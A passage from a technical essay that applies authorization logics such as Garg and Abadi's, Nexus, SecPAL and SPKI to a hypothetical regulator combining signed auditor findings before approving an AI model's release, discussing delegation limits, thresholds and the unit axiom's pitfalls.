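V should accept the conditional from A and hold(M) from B, as the longer derivation does with A and the company, rather than trust A ∨ B about acceptable(M). V then reaches the same conclusion without letting either auditor decide it alone. If V trusted A ∨ B about acceptable(M), it would have to accept "M is acceptable" from either auditor alone, since A ∨ B says whatever A or B says. And if A and B contradicted each other about anything, however minor, A ∨ B would say everything, including that M is acceptable.

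### Why most later logics are constructive

The 1993 calculus uses classical logic, in which a proof may assume that every statement is either true or false. Most later authorization logics, including Garg and Abadi's, are constructive, which means V can't assume that one of two cases holds without evidence for one of them or a premise that one of them holds.

Suppose V has one rule that M is acceptable if its content filter is on, and another that M is acceptable if the filter is off, because the company has promised that a person will then review every answer. In classical logic, V can conclude that M is acceptable without knowing anything about the filter. If M later causes harm, the proof won't show whether V was relying on the filter or on the reviewers. In a constructive logic, V first needs a report on whether the filter is on, and that report becomes part of the proof. *Logical Attestation*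 (Sirer, de Bruijn et al., 2011) gives this as the reason for choosing a constructive logic, since its proofs "leave an audit trail for their inferences".

*Evidence-based Audit* (Vaughan, Jia and colleagues, 2008) proposes storing proofs as log entries. A small trusted program called a kernel guards a resource such as a file. To use the resource, any other program must give the kernel a proof that the policy allows the operation. The kernel stores the proof, carries out the operation and stores a signed receipt. If the rules allowed something that nobody intended, an investigator can see from the stored proof which rules were responsible. The investigator has to trust only the kernel and the proof checker, not the program that asked for access.

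V could use such a log in the same way. If M helps someone make a weapon six months after V approved it, V can check which of the eighteen starting lines was wrong.

Vaughan and colleagues also point out that simplifying a proof can show which policy statements were relevant to it. This would help V detect padding. A company might include a famous auditor's favourable finding in a proof that doesn't need it, and removing the detours from the proof would show that the finding was unnecessary.

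### What a computer can decide

V wants a computer to check whether acceptable(M) follows from a set of signed statements. Whether a program can always answer depends on the logic. Garg and Abadi settled this for several logics by translating them into S4, a well-studied modal logic.

S4 adds one symbol, □, to classical logic. The formula □s means that s holds in every possible world that is reachable from the current one. Every world can reach itself, and anything reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. The main parts of the translation are:

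```
p                becomes  □p
s → t            becomes  □(s → t)
A says s         becomes  □(A ∨ s)
A speaks for B   becomes  □(A → B)
```

Here p is a basic statement, such as served(M), and the s and t on the right stand for their translations. The translation leaves "and" and "or" between statements unchanged.

Oddly, the principal A has become a statement that can be true or false, which Garg and Abadi suggest reading as "A is unhappy". Then "A says s" means that s holds in every reachable world where A is happy, and "A speaks for B" means that B is unhappy wherever A is.

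The rule for "speaks for" works because, when A speaks for B, A is happy in every world where B is happy. So if s holds wherever A is happy, it also holds wherever B is happy, and B says s. The blended principal A ∨ B is unhappy if either auditor is, so only the worlds where both are happy count. In those worlds, both auditors' statements are true, along with anything that follows from combining them.

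Garg and Abadi proved that a formula is provable in their logic exactly when its translation is provable in S4. The result covers the basic logic, the version with "speaks for" and handoff, and the version with blended principals. An existing procedure decides S4 in polynomial space, so a program can always decide whether a formula in any of the three logics is provable, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. The time can still grow exponentially. A much better procedure is unlikely, because plain constructive logic, without any principals, is already this hard.

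The translation also helps V show that a conclusion does not follow from the premises. To do this, V describes a possible world where all the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Without line 14, one such world is where the company let A test some other model, so served(M) is false and A has no result for M. Every remaining premise holds in that world, but acceptable(M) is false. This shows that no proof of acceptable(M) exists from those premises, not just that V's computer failed to find one. Garg and Abadi suggest that descriptions of such worlds could themselves serve as evidence in authorization decisions.

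Decidability is easy to lose. V will probably want general rules that begin "for every model x", so that it doesn't have to write a new set for each product. Garg (2007) notes in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization* that a logic with such rules is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. The full 1993 theory of compound principals is also undecidable. Abadi and colleagues tried a narrower question, whether a given principal is strong enough to match an entry on an access list, and found that answering it takes exponential time. They then restricted how compounds could combine until a simple algorithm worked, and their prototype ran fast enough that they thought it might be practical.

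### Letting the company find the proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to Garg, the work of checking a proof grows in proportion to its length, even in a logic where the search for a proof might never end. Proof-carrying authorization therefore requires whoever makes a request to supply the proof. This is usually reasonable, because people who are entitled to something tend to know why.

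Garg's example is a digital library that lets students at subscribing universities download articles. Alice's proof that she may download an article depends on three statements. Two are the library's own policies, which need no proof. Only the third, that Alice is a student, needs a certificate signed by her university. Of V's eighteen lines, seven likewise need signatures, and V already knows the other eleven.

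Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, built a working version for web pages. In their example, a professor posts exam answers that only students in the class may read, and only after 8 p.m. The exchange goes like this:

1. Alice's computer asks for the page, and the server replies with a statement that it must prove.
2. Her computer tries to prove it, fails, and asks the server who may read the page.
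3. The server replies that students on the registrar's list for the course may read it after 8 p.m.
4. Her computer gets a certificate from the registrar, which says that Alice is taking the course until the end of the semester.
5. It builds the proof and sends it, and the server checks the proof and returns the page.

Alice only has to ask for the page. A company could seek V's approval in much the same way. V would publish the statement to be proved, and the company would collect any missing findings.

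Unlike Alice, who gains nothing by hiding her certificate, a company might gain a lot by hiding an unfavourable finding. V's checker wouldn't detect the omission, because in these logics a new statement never invalidates an old proof. The seven signatures would still be enough to prove acceptable(M) even if ten other auditors had found serious problems. To protect against this, V would have to add a premise that the company has disclosed all the findings, and get someone other than the company to vouch for it.

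### Nexus, the closest working precedent

Nexus is an experimental operating system from Cornell University that Sirer and colleagues built around an authorization logic. Its programs exchange labels of the form "P says S". Programs can invent their own predicates, so two programs may both use "isTypeSafe" with different meanings. Nexus doesn't prevent this mismatch, and whoever relies on a label has to decide what its predicate means.

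One of the team's examples concerns a sensitive file that a program may read only before 19 March, and only if the program can't leak the contents to the disk or the network. The simplest solution would be for some company to sign a list of trustworthy programs, identified by their digests. But users could then run only the programs on the list. Nexus can instead accept any program, X, that passes an analysis:

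1. An analyser maps which running programs can send messages to which others. Nexus issues a label saying that this particular process speaks for the analyser.
2. The analyser says that no chain of connections leads from X to the file system, and that none leads from X to the name server.
3. A program called SafetyCertifier finds these labels and issues a new one, "SafetyCertifier says safe(X)".
4. The file has a goal formula, which states what a program must prove in order to open it. In this case, the owner must say that the date is before 19 March, X must say that it wants to open the file, and SafetyCertifier must say safe(X).
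5. X sends a proof of the goal formula with its request. A guard checks the proof and the labels, and lets the request through if both are in order.

X has to supply the proof because proof search in Nexus's logic is undecidable.

This setup closely matches V's. The analyser corresponds to an auditor, the goal formula to line 18, and the guard to V's computer. Sirer and colleagues mention that the guard could apply the definition of safe(X) itself, without a separate certifier. V should prefer to derive safe(X) this way, because the analyser's labels then stay in the proof, where V can inspect them. If V sees only "SafetyCertifier says safe(X)", it has to trust the certifier that the labels existed and met the definition.

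The two cases differ in what their findings establish. The analyser checks every connection that exists at the time, so if it finds no path, none exists. A's forty prompts can't rule out dangerous help in this way. Nexus is good evidence that a computer can combine labels from several sources and enforce the result, but it avoids the hardest part of V's problem by using properties that software can check completely.

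Another Nexus application, TruDocs, is relevant when someone reports a weak result as "passed". It issues a certificate that an excerpt speaks for the original document if the excerpt follows a set of rules. The rules can allow changes such as replacing some text with ellipses or adding comments in square brackets, and can limit the length and number of excerpts. A similar tool could check the quotations from A's report in the company's brochure. Checking a summary in the company's own words would be much harder.

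Authorization took little computing time. On a desktop computer with a 2.13 GHz processor, the checker took less than a millisecond for every proof shorter than 15 steps, as all the team's practical proofs were. In a social network the team built to test the system, authorization took about 1 millisecond, or as little as 20 processor cycles when Nexus could reuse an earlier result. Accepting a cryptographically signed label took about a thousand times as long as accepting one that the operating system authenticated directly, so Nexus avoided signatures where it could.

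V can't avoid them, because its statements come from other organisations. But V's derivation has only sixteen steps, and V might run it a few times a year. An operating system makes such decisions constantly, so Nexus needed the caching.

More recent work applies similar ideas to the software supply chain (all the people and tools that contribute to a finished program). *Policy Transparency*, from Google Research, proposes writing policies in authorization logic and recording every claim made in that language in a transparency log, where outsiders can discover abusive ones. Tom Binder, an engineer at Google DeepMind, describes a working system at Google in which developers sign time-limited claims about a program and record the signatures in a public log. The claims are supposed to be falsifiable, meaning there is a clear procedure for proving them wrong. That would be a good requirement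 for audit findings too. But since the developers sign these claims about their own programs, V would have to treat them like the company's statement in line 7, not like the findings of A, B and C.

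## Limiting what is delegated

In the derivation above, V decided separately what to accept from A, B and C. A regulator who deals with dozens of auditors would rather trust one accreditor, R, and let R choose the auditors. The obvious way to write an accreditation is "A speaks for R". Suppose V trusts R about M's properties and also accepts handoff for R, so that R can choose who speaks for it. R accredits A, and A then signs one sentence about a firm, X.

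```
1. R says (A speaks for R)     R's accreditation
2. A says (X speaks for R)     signed by A
3. A speaks for R              from 1, by handoff
4. R says (X speaks for R)     from 2 and 3, by "speaks for"
5. X speaks for R              from 4, by handoff
```

The inferences in lines 3 to 5 make X an accredited auditor, although R has never seen that firm. X can now accredit another firm as an auditor, and R's files still list only A.

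"Speaks for" gives A too much authority. It covers every subject, so R says whatever A says, even about M's security, which A never tested. It also lets A pass all of that authority to someone else.

### By subject

Howell and Kotz (1999), in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, added a subject to the 1993 calculus. They write "A speaks for R regarding T", where T is a set of statements. The rule is:

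```
(A speaks for R regarding T) and (A says s)  →  (R says s),   if s is in T
```

If T contains only findings about biological misuse, A can't speak for R about M's security. Line 4 above also fails, because "X speaks for R" isn't in T.

But X can still gain authority if A signs "X speaks for A", which V will normally accept because auditors need to certify their own keys. X's findings then count as A's, so its findings on biological misuse count as R's. A chain of delegations covers only the subjects that every delegation in it covers. If R's delegation to A covers biological and chemical misuse, and A's delegation to X covers chemical misuse and security, then X speaks for R only about chemical misuse. Howell and Kotz wanted this result so that people could share part of their access without going back to the owner, but it is less welcome when they are sharing an accreditation.

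R can also limit T by date. Howell and Kotz treat the time of an operation as part of the statement about it, so T could cover only tests run in 2026. The delegation would then not apply to later tests, and no one would need to cancel it.

Negation is more troublesome because, under the definition that Howell and Kotz mainly use, authority over a statement also gives authority over its denial. If R lets A report that M gives serious help, R has also let A report that M doesn't. If A mistakenly signs both, in different documents, then R says both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so R also says that M's weights are secure and that X is accredited. Howell and Kotz warn that "a logical system can present the illusion of restricted delegation".

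One solution is to keep denials out of T and use a weaker definition, under which a delegation means only the rule above. An auditor that contradicts itself can then make R say anything in T, but nothing unrelated to T. SPKI, a certificate system described below, avoids the problem because its permissions can't express denials. Audit findings are more exposed because it is natural to write "M does not give serious help". This is another reason to encode "found" and "not found" as separate predicates, which the logic doesn't treat as contradictory. But V's computer then won't detect a conflict between them unless V adds a rule for it.

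Nexus, the experimental operating system from Cornell, supports a similar restriction. In its logic, a delegation can end with an "on" clause that names the subject it covers, so R could sign "A speaks for R on biological misuse".

Jaggard, Syverson and Meadows (2024), in *A Logic of Sattestation*, use labels for the same purpose. In their logic, one organisation can vouch that a web address and a cryptographic key belong together, and can add a label such as "news". A reader might trust a press-freedom group to vouch for news sites but nothing else. Jaggard and colleagues prove that whatever a principal trusts is either an initial assumption or connected to the initial assumptions by a chain of delegations, and they give an algorithm that finds every trusted statement and always stops. With these results, V could print a full list of the auditors it currently trusts and the chain that led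 to each.

Their labels would fit audits less well. If two labels are both more general than a third, one of those two must be more general than the other. "French recipes" can therefore come under "French" or under "recipes", but not both. R would have to put an attack on M's biological safeguards under either biological misuse or safeguards. The logic also leaves out time and cannot handle false beliefs. V could use it to keep track of who is accredited, but not to judge whether their findings are right.

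### By depth

SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, is an experimental internet standard for certificates that grant permissions to keys. Each certificate has a yes-or-no field that controls whether the recipient may delegate the permission further. If R sets the field to "no", A can use its accreditation but can't pass it on.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) records the working group's argument about this field. Some members wanted no control over delegation, arguing that people who may not delegate can still lend out their private key or set up a service that signs whatever someone else sends. Others wanted the yes-or-no field. They imagined the US Commerce Department letting manufacturers declare encryption software exportable. The department would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it wouldn't let manufacturers pass that power on.

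A third camp wanted a numeric limit on the depth of delegation, to stop permissions from spreading too far. This was the original design, but the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right number. Someone might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many delegates each person appoints.

R is in much the same position as the Commerce Department, since it wants to inspect each auditor itself. But B signed its finding with a laboratory key that it had certified with its main key. If R's accreditation of B's main key forbade delegation, the finding wouldn't count as R's, even though B did the work. If R allowed one more step of delegation, B could use it for an outside firm instead. The logic can't distinguish B's laboratory from an outside firm, because it represents either case as just two keys.

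Howell and Kotz side with the members who wanted no control. They call delegation control futile and add that the workarounds destroy the record of who was really acting. For audits, this objection is only partly right. A could put its own name on X's report, and no rule would detect it. But A would then be answerable for the report, which is much of what R wants from an accreditation. So the field helps establish who is responsible, though V shouldn't take it as evidence that A did the work.

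*Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) returned to numeric limits and let each delegation set its own depth. The right limit depends on the setting. *SAFE* (Thummala, 2016), which describes a system for assembling signed credentials, reports an average length of four for delegation chains in the internet's domain name system and a maximum of eight in a sample. Accreditation chains could quickly approach these lengths, since a chain from an international body through R and A to A's laboratory key already has three delegations.

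Numbers have a loophole too, which Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2006), in *SecPAL*, set out to close. SecPAL is an authorization language from Microsoft Research. Its delegations have the form "R says A can say s", with a depth of either zero, which forbids further delegation, or infinity, which allows any amount. Suppose V's computer holds these four statements:

```
R says A can say[0] tested(M)
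A says tested(M) if reviewed(M)
A says X can say[∞] reviewed(M)
X says reviewed(M)
```

R has forbidden A to delegate tested(M). A instead delegates a different statement, reviewed(M), to X and arranges for tested(M) to follow from it. R then says tested(M) on X's word, although A has not strictly broken the rule. According to Becker and colleagues, this trick defeats the depth limits in Delegation Logic and in XrML, a language for digital licences.

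SecPAL blocks the trick by applying R's depth limit of zero to the whole branch of the proof beneath it. Within that branch, only statements that A itself issued count, so X's review can't be used. Becker and colleagues proved that this holds for every delegation of depth zero. SecPAL can still express other depths by nesting delegations, as in "R says A can say[0] that x can say[0] tested(M)". This lets A choose one more auditor, x, who can't choose another.

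SecPAL can also let a delegation chain grow to any length, as long as each new delegate has a specified property. In Becker and colleagues' example, each new delegate needs an email address at a particular company. R could instead require each new auditor to have a certificate showing that M's developer doesn't own it. This probably suits accreditation better than limiting the chain's length, which is a poor guide to whether the last auditor is independent or competent.

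### By number

V may not want to rely on any single auditor, however carefully R chose it. A threshold requires k out of n principals to agree. Howell and Kotz show that thresholds add nothing new to the logic, since "any two of A, B and C" is shorthand for delegations to the three joint principals "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". The shorthand is still useful because "any five of ten" would otherwise take 252 delegations.

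Delegation Logic has static thresholds, which list the eligible principals by name, and dynamic thresholds, which describe them. With a dynamic threshold, a bank can require any two cashiers to approve a transaction and use other statements to determine who is a cashier. The bank can then hire people without rewriting its policy. *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) presents RT, a family of role-based languages that can express similar thresholds. RT can also express separation of duty, which requires different people to carry out different steps. V could use separation of duty to stop the firm that built M's safeguards from also testing them.

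V would probably want a dynamic threshold, such as this one:

```
V accepts tested(M) if
    a found nothing in M,  a is accredited,
    b found nothing in M,  b is accredited,
    a ≠ b
```

Without the last line, the computer could match a and b to the same auditor, and one finding would be enough. Even with it, the computer only checks that the two names differ. In SecPAL's implementation, names stand for public keys, and B has two keys. V therefore has to count organisations, using signed statements about who holds each key and who owns each auditor. These can rule out known connections between auditors, but not secret collusion. (Honest auditors can also make the same mistakes, a separate problem that statistics has to deal with.)

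Delegation can defeat a threshold as well. *Restricted Delegation* (Howell and Kotz, 2000) describes a server that only the chief information officer and the system administrator, acting together, can change. A webmaster obtains a limited delegation from each of them and can then make any change that both delegations allow. This is convenient for running a server, but if A and B both delegate their biological testing to X, a single test by X makes both of them say that M gave no serious help, which meets V's threshold of two. To prevent this, V should count only findings that the auditors issued themselves, as SecPAL's delegation depth of zero allows.

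V should also set a threshold of several auditors for "not found" but investigate a single "found", since only "not found" depends on how hard the auditor looked. Requiring two approvals protects a bank against one dishonest cashier, but in an audit the same rule could let two auditors who found nothing outvote a third who found that M gives serious help.

### Why many of these languages use Datalog

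Delegation Logic, RT and SecPAL all build on Datalog or translate into it. Datalog is a simple language of if-then rules, such as:

```
accredited(x) if accredited(y) and vouches(y, x)
```

To find out who is accredited, a computer starts from the known facts and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. This always ends because the rules can't introduce new names, so the number of possible facts is finite. With 100 names, for example, there are only 10,000 possible facts of the form vouches(y, x). For a fixed set of rules, the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of facts.

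Datalog can also handle circular vouching. If A vouches for B and B vouches for A, the standard search method of Prolog, a related language, can run forever, but a Datalog system that keeps track of what it has already tried will stop. Becker and colleagues report that evaluation of XrML, an authorization language not based on Datalog, is not guaranteed to finish.

In return, V can't express much of what it would want to. Plain Datalog has no arithmetic, so V can't write "the upper limit is below 1%" or "the test took place within the last ninety days". It can't conclude that one of two statements is true without concluding which one. It also can't use "not".

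SecPAL restores some of this by allowing comparisons between numbers, dates and file paths, as long as every variable in a comparison already has a value when the computer reaches it. The computer then only has to check statements such as "7 ≤ 10", not solve for an unknown.

SecPAL allows "not" only in the final question, not in the signed statements. V could ask whether R says M is tested and whether there is no statement that R has suspended A. But "not" here means only that the computer can't derive such a statement from the records it has, and the company may have left some records out.

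### Who could ever become accredited

V can use the rules so far to work out who is accredited today. V may also want to know whether X could ever become accredited as other people add and withdraw delegations. In HRU, a classic model of access control, no program can answer such questions in every case. For delegation languages, however, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005) proved in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* that the main security questions they studied are decidable, and that most questions about whether someone could gain a permission can be answered in polynomial time.

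In these languages too, a new statement never removes an old conclusion, so V can test the worst case, in which everyone it doesn't control signs every delegation they can. If X still isn't accredited, no smaller set of those signatures will accredit X. With the plain "speaks for" version of R's accreditation, the test shows that A could get anyone accredited. If V counts only statements that R issued itself, as with a depth of zero, only the auditors R names are accredited in the test.

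Containment questions, such as whether everyone who is accredited will always have passed R's inspection, are harder. An extra delegation might add people to either group, so V can't answer them by assuming that everyone signs everything. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough found that answering these questions takes more computation in richer policy languages. V should therefore be cautious about adding features to its language, even if everyday decisions would remain fast.

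### Who established a claim and who passed it on

V would often like to distinguish "A tested M" from "A passed on X's test of M". Early versions of Cyberlogic, the logic for business conducted through signed evidence, included this distinction. *Towards Secure and Trusted-by-Design Smart Contracts* (Dargaye, Gürcan and colleagues, 2024) explains that a principal attests to a claim directly if it could have established the claim itself and is accountable for it, and indirectly if another principal passed the claim to it.

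Distinguishing direct from indirect attestation gives another way to limit the depth of delegation. Under one delegation rule, R indirectly attests to whatever A attests to directly, so A's own test counts but a test by X that A passes on does not. Another rule also accepts A's indirect attestations, which allows chains of any length. Howell and Kotz get a similar effect by splitting each principal in two. One half says only what the principal has signed, and the other half also says whatever its delegates say.

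Dargaye and colleagues suggest using these attestations when someone has to trust a claim they can't check. For example, a software company claims to have verified a library, and a developer who can't see inside the library uses that claim as a premise attributed to the company. If a function in the library turns out to be faulty, the developer can identify who is accountable. V relies on auditors in much the same way.

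Their implementation keeps the distinction, but the main version of Cyberlogic has dropped it. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* explains that the proof system lost cut elimination when it had both kinds of attestation.

A cut is the use of a lemma. Suppose one proof derives secure(M) from C's signed statements, and another derives acceptable(M) with secure(M) as a premise. A cut joins them into one proof. A system has cut elimination if every proof that uses lemmas can be rewritten without them. In most such systems, the rewritten proof contains only pieces of the premises and the conclusion, so a computer searching for a proof doesn't have to guess a useful lemma from infinitely many. Such a system is also usually easy to prove consistent, because any provable contradiction would have a proof without lemmas, and one can check that the rules allow no such proof.

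Without cut elimination, some conclusions may be provable only by a detour through a lemma. V would then have no guarantee that it could remove the detours from a company's proof to show that a famous auditor's finding was unnecessary. Cyberlogic's developers chose to keep cut elimination, which meant giving up the distinction.

The current version can still limit a delegation by subject. One principal attests that another controls a particular predicate, and the authority covers only that predicate. The current version can also restrict whose knowledge a proof may use. In the Cyberlogic report's example, a principal accepts that the critical parts of a system are in order only if the proof draws only on its own knowledge and that of one trusted colleague. For the other parts, it also accepts information from a less trusted source. V could similarly allow the company's statements in routine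 parts of a proof but exclude them from any proof of secure(M).

The research institute SRI International published the Cyberlogic report and also developed the Evidential Tool Bus, which combines attested results from different software-analysis tools. One tool might search a program for errors while another proves that part of it is correct. The Tool Bus has its own form of Datalog, in which a computation can determine whether a predicate holds, and it can produce certificates for its conclusions. Plain Datalog can be shown to always stop by a counting argument, but that argument doesn't apply here because the Tool Bus's rules can refer to an unlimited range of objects.

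This is close to what V needs to collect and combine results, although V can't rerun the judgement of A's two biologists as it could rerun a software tool.

### Linking institutions that use different logics

If accreditors in two countries adopt different logics, V may be unable to use a proof from one of them. In *xDomain*, Bauer, Jia and colleagues (2009) propose a way to link such institutions without making them agree on a logic. In their example, the ACM, a computing society, opens its digital library to members of partner universities, and each university decides who counts as a member. Carnegie Mellon accepts anyone on its campus network, while the University of North Carolina (UNC) accepts anyone signed in to its own system.

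UNC could simply sign a statement each time a student wanted an article. But it would have to run an online service to do so, and the ACM's records would no longer show why UNC had let the student in. Bauer and colleagues instead wrap UNC's conclusion in a formula of this form:

```
seal(UNC's key, digest of UNC's logic, statement)
```

The seal means that the statement has a proof in the logic UNC defined. The student's computer sends the ACM a proof in two parts. The ACM's checker uses UNC's rules to check the part inside the seal, then uses the sealed statement as a premise under the ACM's own rules. It never applies one institution's rules to the other's part of the proof, so a flaw in UNC's logic can't make the ACM's logic inconsistent.

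A flaw in UNC's logic could still let the wrong person in. Bauer and colleagues say that the ACM must trust UNC to both design its logic and delegate properly. The ACM could inspect the logic by hand, ask for machine-checked proofs about it, or accept it without checking.

V would face the same choice with a foreign accreditor. If that accreditor's logic allowed unrestricted handoff, X could become accredited inside the seal through the three inferences at the start of this section. The proof would be valid, so V's computer would accept the result, although V could see what had happened because the whole proof comes with the seal.

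V can reduce the risk by accepting only one kind of sealed statement, such as "this auditor is accredited for biological misuse". It should also specify the digest of the logic it has inspected. In the example from Bauer and colleagues, the ACM's certificate accepts any digest, so UNC could change its rules later without asking. If V's policy specifies the digest, a proof under new rules will fail until V has read them.

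## When the rules themselves license false conclusions

V can check every step of a company's proof and still reach a false conclusion if one of the rules is bad. The rule that causes the most trouble looks harmless. It is the unit axiom, under which every principal says every true statement:

```
s → (A says s)
```

Logicians have a good reason to want it. Suppose R accredits A with a conditional statement instead of "A speaks for R".

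```
1. R says ((A says tested(M)) → tested(M))    R's accreditation
2. A says tested(M)                           A's finding
3. R says (A says tested(M))                  from 2, by the unit axiom
4. R says tested(M)                           from 1 and 3, by closure
```

Without line 3, the accreditation would have no effect, because R has never mentioned A's finding. Garg and Abadi use the same pattern in an example where an administrator lets Bob decide whether to delete a file.

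### How one mistake can prove everything

In classical logic, the unit axiom and closure together imply this formula:

```
(A says s) → (s or (A says false))
```

Here "false" is a statement that can't hold, and every other statement follows from it. So whenever A says something, either it is true or A says everything. The proof is short:

1. Suppose A says s.
2. In classical logic, either s holds or "not s" holds.
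3. If s holds, the formula's conclusion holds too.
4. If "not s" holds, then A says "not s", by the unit axiom.
5. A now says both s and "not s", so by closure A says false.
6. Either way, s holds or A says false.

An auditor that signs one false statement therefore also says every other statement. Suppose V lets A control findings about biological misuse in any model. A misreads one of M's answers and signs that M gave no serious help on any of forty prompts, when it gave serious help on one. A then also says that another model, N, gave no serious help, although A has never tested N. A controls that statement too, so V is committed to accepting it. If R made a similar mistake, R would say that every firm is accredited.

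The formula can mislead V even if V never learns of a mistake. Suppose C, whom V trusts only on security, says that M's safeguards are robust. V doesn't accept C's word on safeguards, but V can still use the formula to infer that either the safeguards are robust or C says false. If C says false, then C says that M's weights are secure, which V accepts because it trusts C on security. V can therefore derive "M's safeguards are robust or its weights are secure", even though C has signed nothing about security.

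### What constructive logic blocks

Constructive logic rejects step 2 because V can't split the argument into two cases without evidence for or against s. In *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, Garg and Pfenning recall that Abadi noted the classical result in a survey, *Logic in Access Control* (2003). They reply that the formula isn't provable in their logic, because a proof of "A says s" doesn't generally give anyone a proof of s or a proof that A says some other statement.

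In *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency*, Abadi (2006) found the same benefit in a logic based on the Dependency Core Calculus (DCC), which programming-language researchers had designed to track which program results depend on which inputs. The unit axiom is a theorem of this logic, and Abadi wrote in a set of slides that such theorems follow "apparently without annoying consequences".

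The word "apparently" matters because only step 2 of the proof needs classical logic. If V already has evidence that a statement is false, the remaining steps also work in constructive logic. Suppose B reports that M's safeguards failed, and V accepts this.

```
1. C says robust-B(M)          C's stray remark
2. B says (not robust-B(M))    B's finding
3. not robust-B(M)             from 2, because B controls it
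4. C says (not robust-B(M))    from 3, by the unit axiom
5. C says false                from 1 and 4, by closure
6. C says secure(M)            from 5, by closure
7. secure(M)                   from 6, because C controls it
```

Learning that C was wrong has made things worse, because V has now used the discovery that M's safeguards don't work to "prove" that M's weights are secure.

V can prevent this by keeping negation out of its language. Garg and Pfenning also advise against negation in access policies, because a computer checking that something is not the case might miss a fact on a distant machine. The separate predicates for "found" and "not found" already avoid negation. If V adds a rule to detect conflicts between them, the rule should conclude something harmless, such as conflict(M), because concluding false would again let the auditor's contradiction prove everything.

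The other solution is to drop the unit axiom. Line 4 then disappears, and C is merely wrong about the safeguards.

### What "A says s" has to mean

The unit axiom can lead V to a false conclusion even if every auditor is right. Suppose V requires one auditor's finding for a limited release of M but two for a public release.

```
1. B says robust-B(M)    B's finding
2. robust-B(M)           from 1, because B controls it
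3. A says robust-B(M)    from 2, by the unit axiom
```

Two auditors now say that the safeguards are robust, so V's computer approves the public release. Both statements rest on the same test, which is therefore counted twice even though nobody copied anything.

Whether line 3 is an error depends on what "says" means. Abadi interprets it relative to the program making the decision, here V's computer. "A says s" then means that V's computer could derive s from A's statements together with what V already believes. Line 3 is true on this reading, but only because V already believes that the safeguards are robust. It isn't evidence that A agrees, so V shouldn't count it.

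On another reading, "A says s" means that s is in A's worldview, the set of statements that A believes or would support. Line 3 could then easily be false, because A may never have looked at M's safeguards. The worldview reading is closer to what a regulator means by "auditor A says".

The difference between these readings exposed a fault in the Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL), the logic behind the Nexus operating system. NAL's designers had explained "says" only informally, in terms of worldviews. Hirsch and Clarkson (2012), in *Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL)*, gave the logic an exact semantics, which defines when each formula is true. They found that NAL's rules could derive the unit axiom, which was not valid under this semantics.

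Their counterexample involves two machines. The first machine has a register, a small storage slot, that holds zero. A process on the second machine can't see the register, but the unit axiom implies that the process says the register holds zero. The axiom makes sense only for facts that every principal is guaranteed to know, and few facts about an AI model are like this. For example, if the company changed M's system prompt this morning, the company knows about the change but A does not.

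NAL's designers had not meant to include the unit axiom. They included a weaker rule called necessitation, which allows "A says s" if s is a theorem, meaning that it has a proof with no assumptions. But NAL also let people apply this rule to a temporary assumption:

1. Assume s.
2. Infer that A says s.
3. Withdraw the assumption and conclude that s → (A says s).

The error is in step 2, because s is only an assumption and not a theorem.

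*Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (Hirsch and Clarkson, 2013) repaired this with localized hypotheses. Each line of a proof lists the assumptions it depends on, and moving the conclusion inside "A says" requires moving all of its assumptions inside too. In the notation below, the assumptions are to the left of ⊢ and the conclusion to the right.

```
NAL:       from  s ⊢ s   infer   s ⊢ (A says s)
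Repaired:  from  s ⊢ s   infer   (A says s) ⊢ (A says s)
```

The repaired rule yields only the trivial result that if A says s, then A says s.

Hirsch and Clarkson proved the repaired logic sound and checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Their Coq code runs to about 2,400 lines. The work exposed several bugs in their rules or semantics, which suggests that V shouldn't rely on a logic that people have checked only by hand.

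However, the proof leaves out NAL's groups and restricted delegation. R would use restricted delegation to accredit A for biological misuse alone. The 2012 version of the logic included restricted delegation, but the Coq proof at that time didn't yet cover any delegation.

The unit axiom is sound under some semantics but not others. NAL extends an earlier logic called CDD, the cut-down version of DCC, which also contains the axiom. CDD is therefore unsound under Hirsch and Clarkson's semantics, but Garg and Abadi had proved it sound under the possible-worlds semantics that comes from their S4 translation. In that semantics, a fact that holds in the current world also holds in every world reachable from it, so every principal says it and the unit axiom is valid. Both results are correct because the two semantics give "says" different meanings.

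V should therefore decide what "says" means before it chooses a logic. A soundness proof doesn't protect V if V's policies use a different meaning than the proof does. V needs the worldview reading because it wants to count auditors and hold them responsible for their claims.

Abadi's logic has two more theorems that would be awkward for V. One is handoff, which lets a principal choose who speaks for it. Because handoff is a theorem, V couldn't limit it to the cases where V wants to allow that choice. The other lets V swap the speakers in a chain. From "the company says that A says M is safe", V could derive "A says that the company says M is safe", and could then no longer tell from the formula who was reporting on whom.

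A weaker axiom keeps most of what made the unit axiom attractive. According to Hirsch and Clarkson, Abadi has suggested this one:

```
(A says s) → (B says (A says s))
```

Under this rule, everyone acknowledges what A said, but nobody has to agree with it. This is enough for R's conditional accreditation to work, since R acknowledges A's finding. The rule doesn't turn B's finding about M's safeguards into a finding by A. It would suit auditors who publish their findings in a public log, where anyone can see who signed what.

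Garg and Pfenning's 2006 logic includes the unit axiom, but they rejected it in a later logic, presented in *Stateful Authorization Logic*. Hirsch and Clarkson report that the axiom had led to counterintuitive readings of some formulas about delegation.

### What closure attributes to an auditor

Closure, the rule that principals say whatever follows from what they have said, remains even without the unit axiom. Hirsch and Clarkson's semantics requires closure. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, because a real person never works out all the consequences of their beliefs. Hirsch and Clarkson acknowledge its known flaws, but it has been a standard assumption of authorization logics from the beginning.

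Closure could attribute a claim to an auditor that the auditor never meant to make. Suppose A states in its main report that M gave no serious help. An appendix lists the graders' scores, including a 4 for prompt 17, and A's rubric counts any score of 4 or more as serious help. It follows by closure that A says M gave serious help, although nobody at A has noticed that the score implies this.

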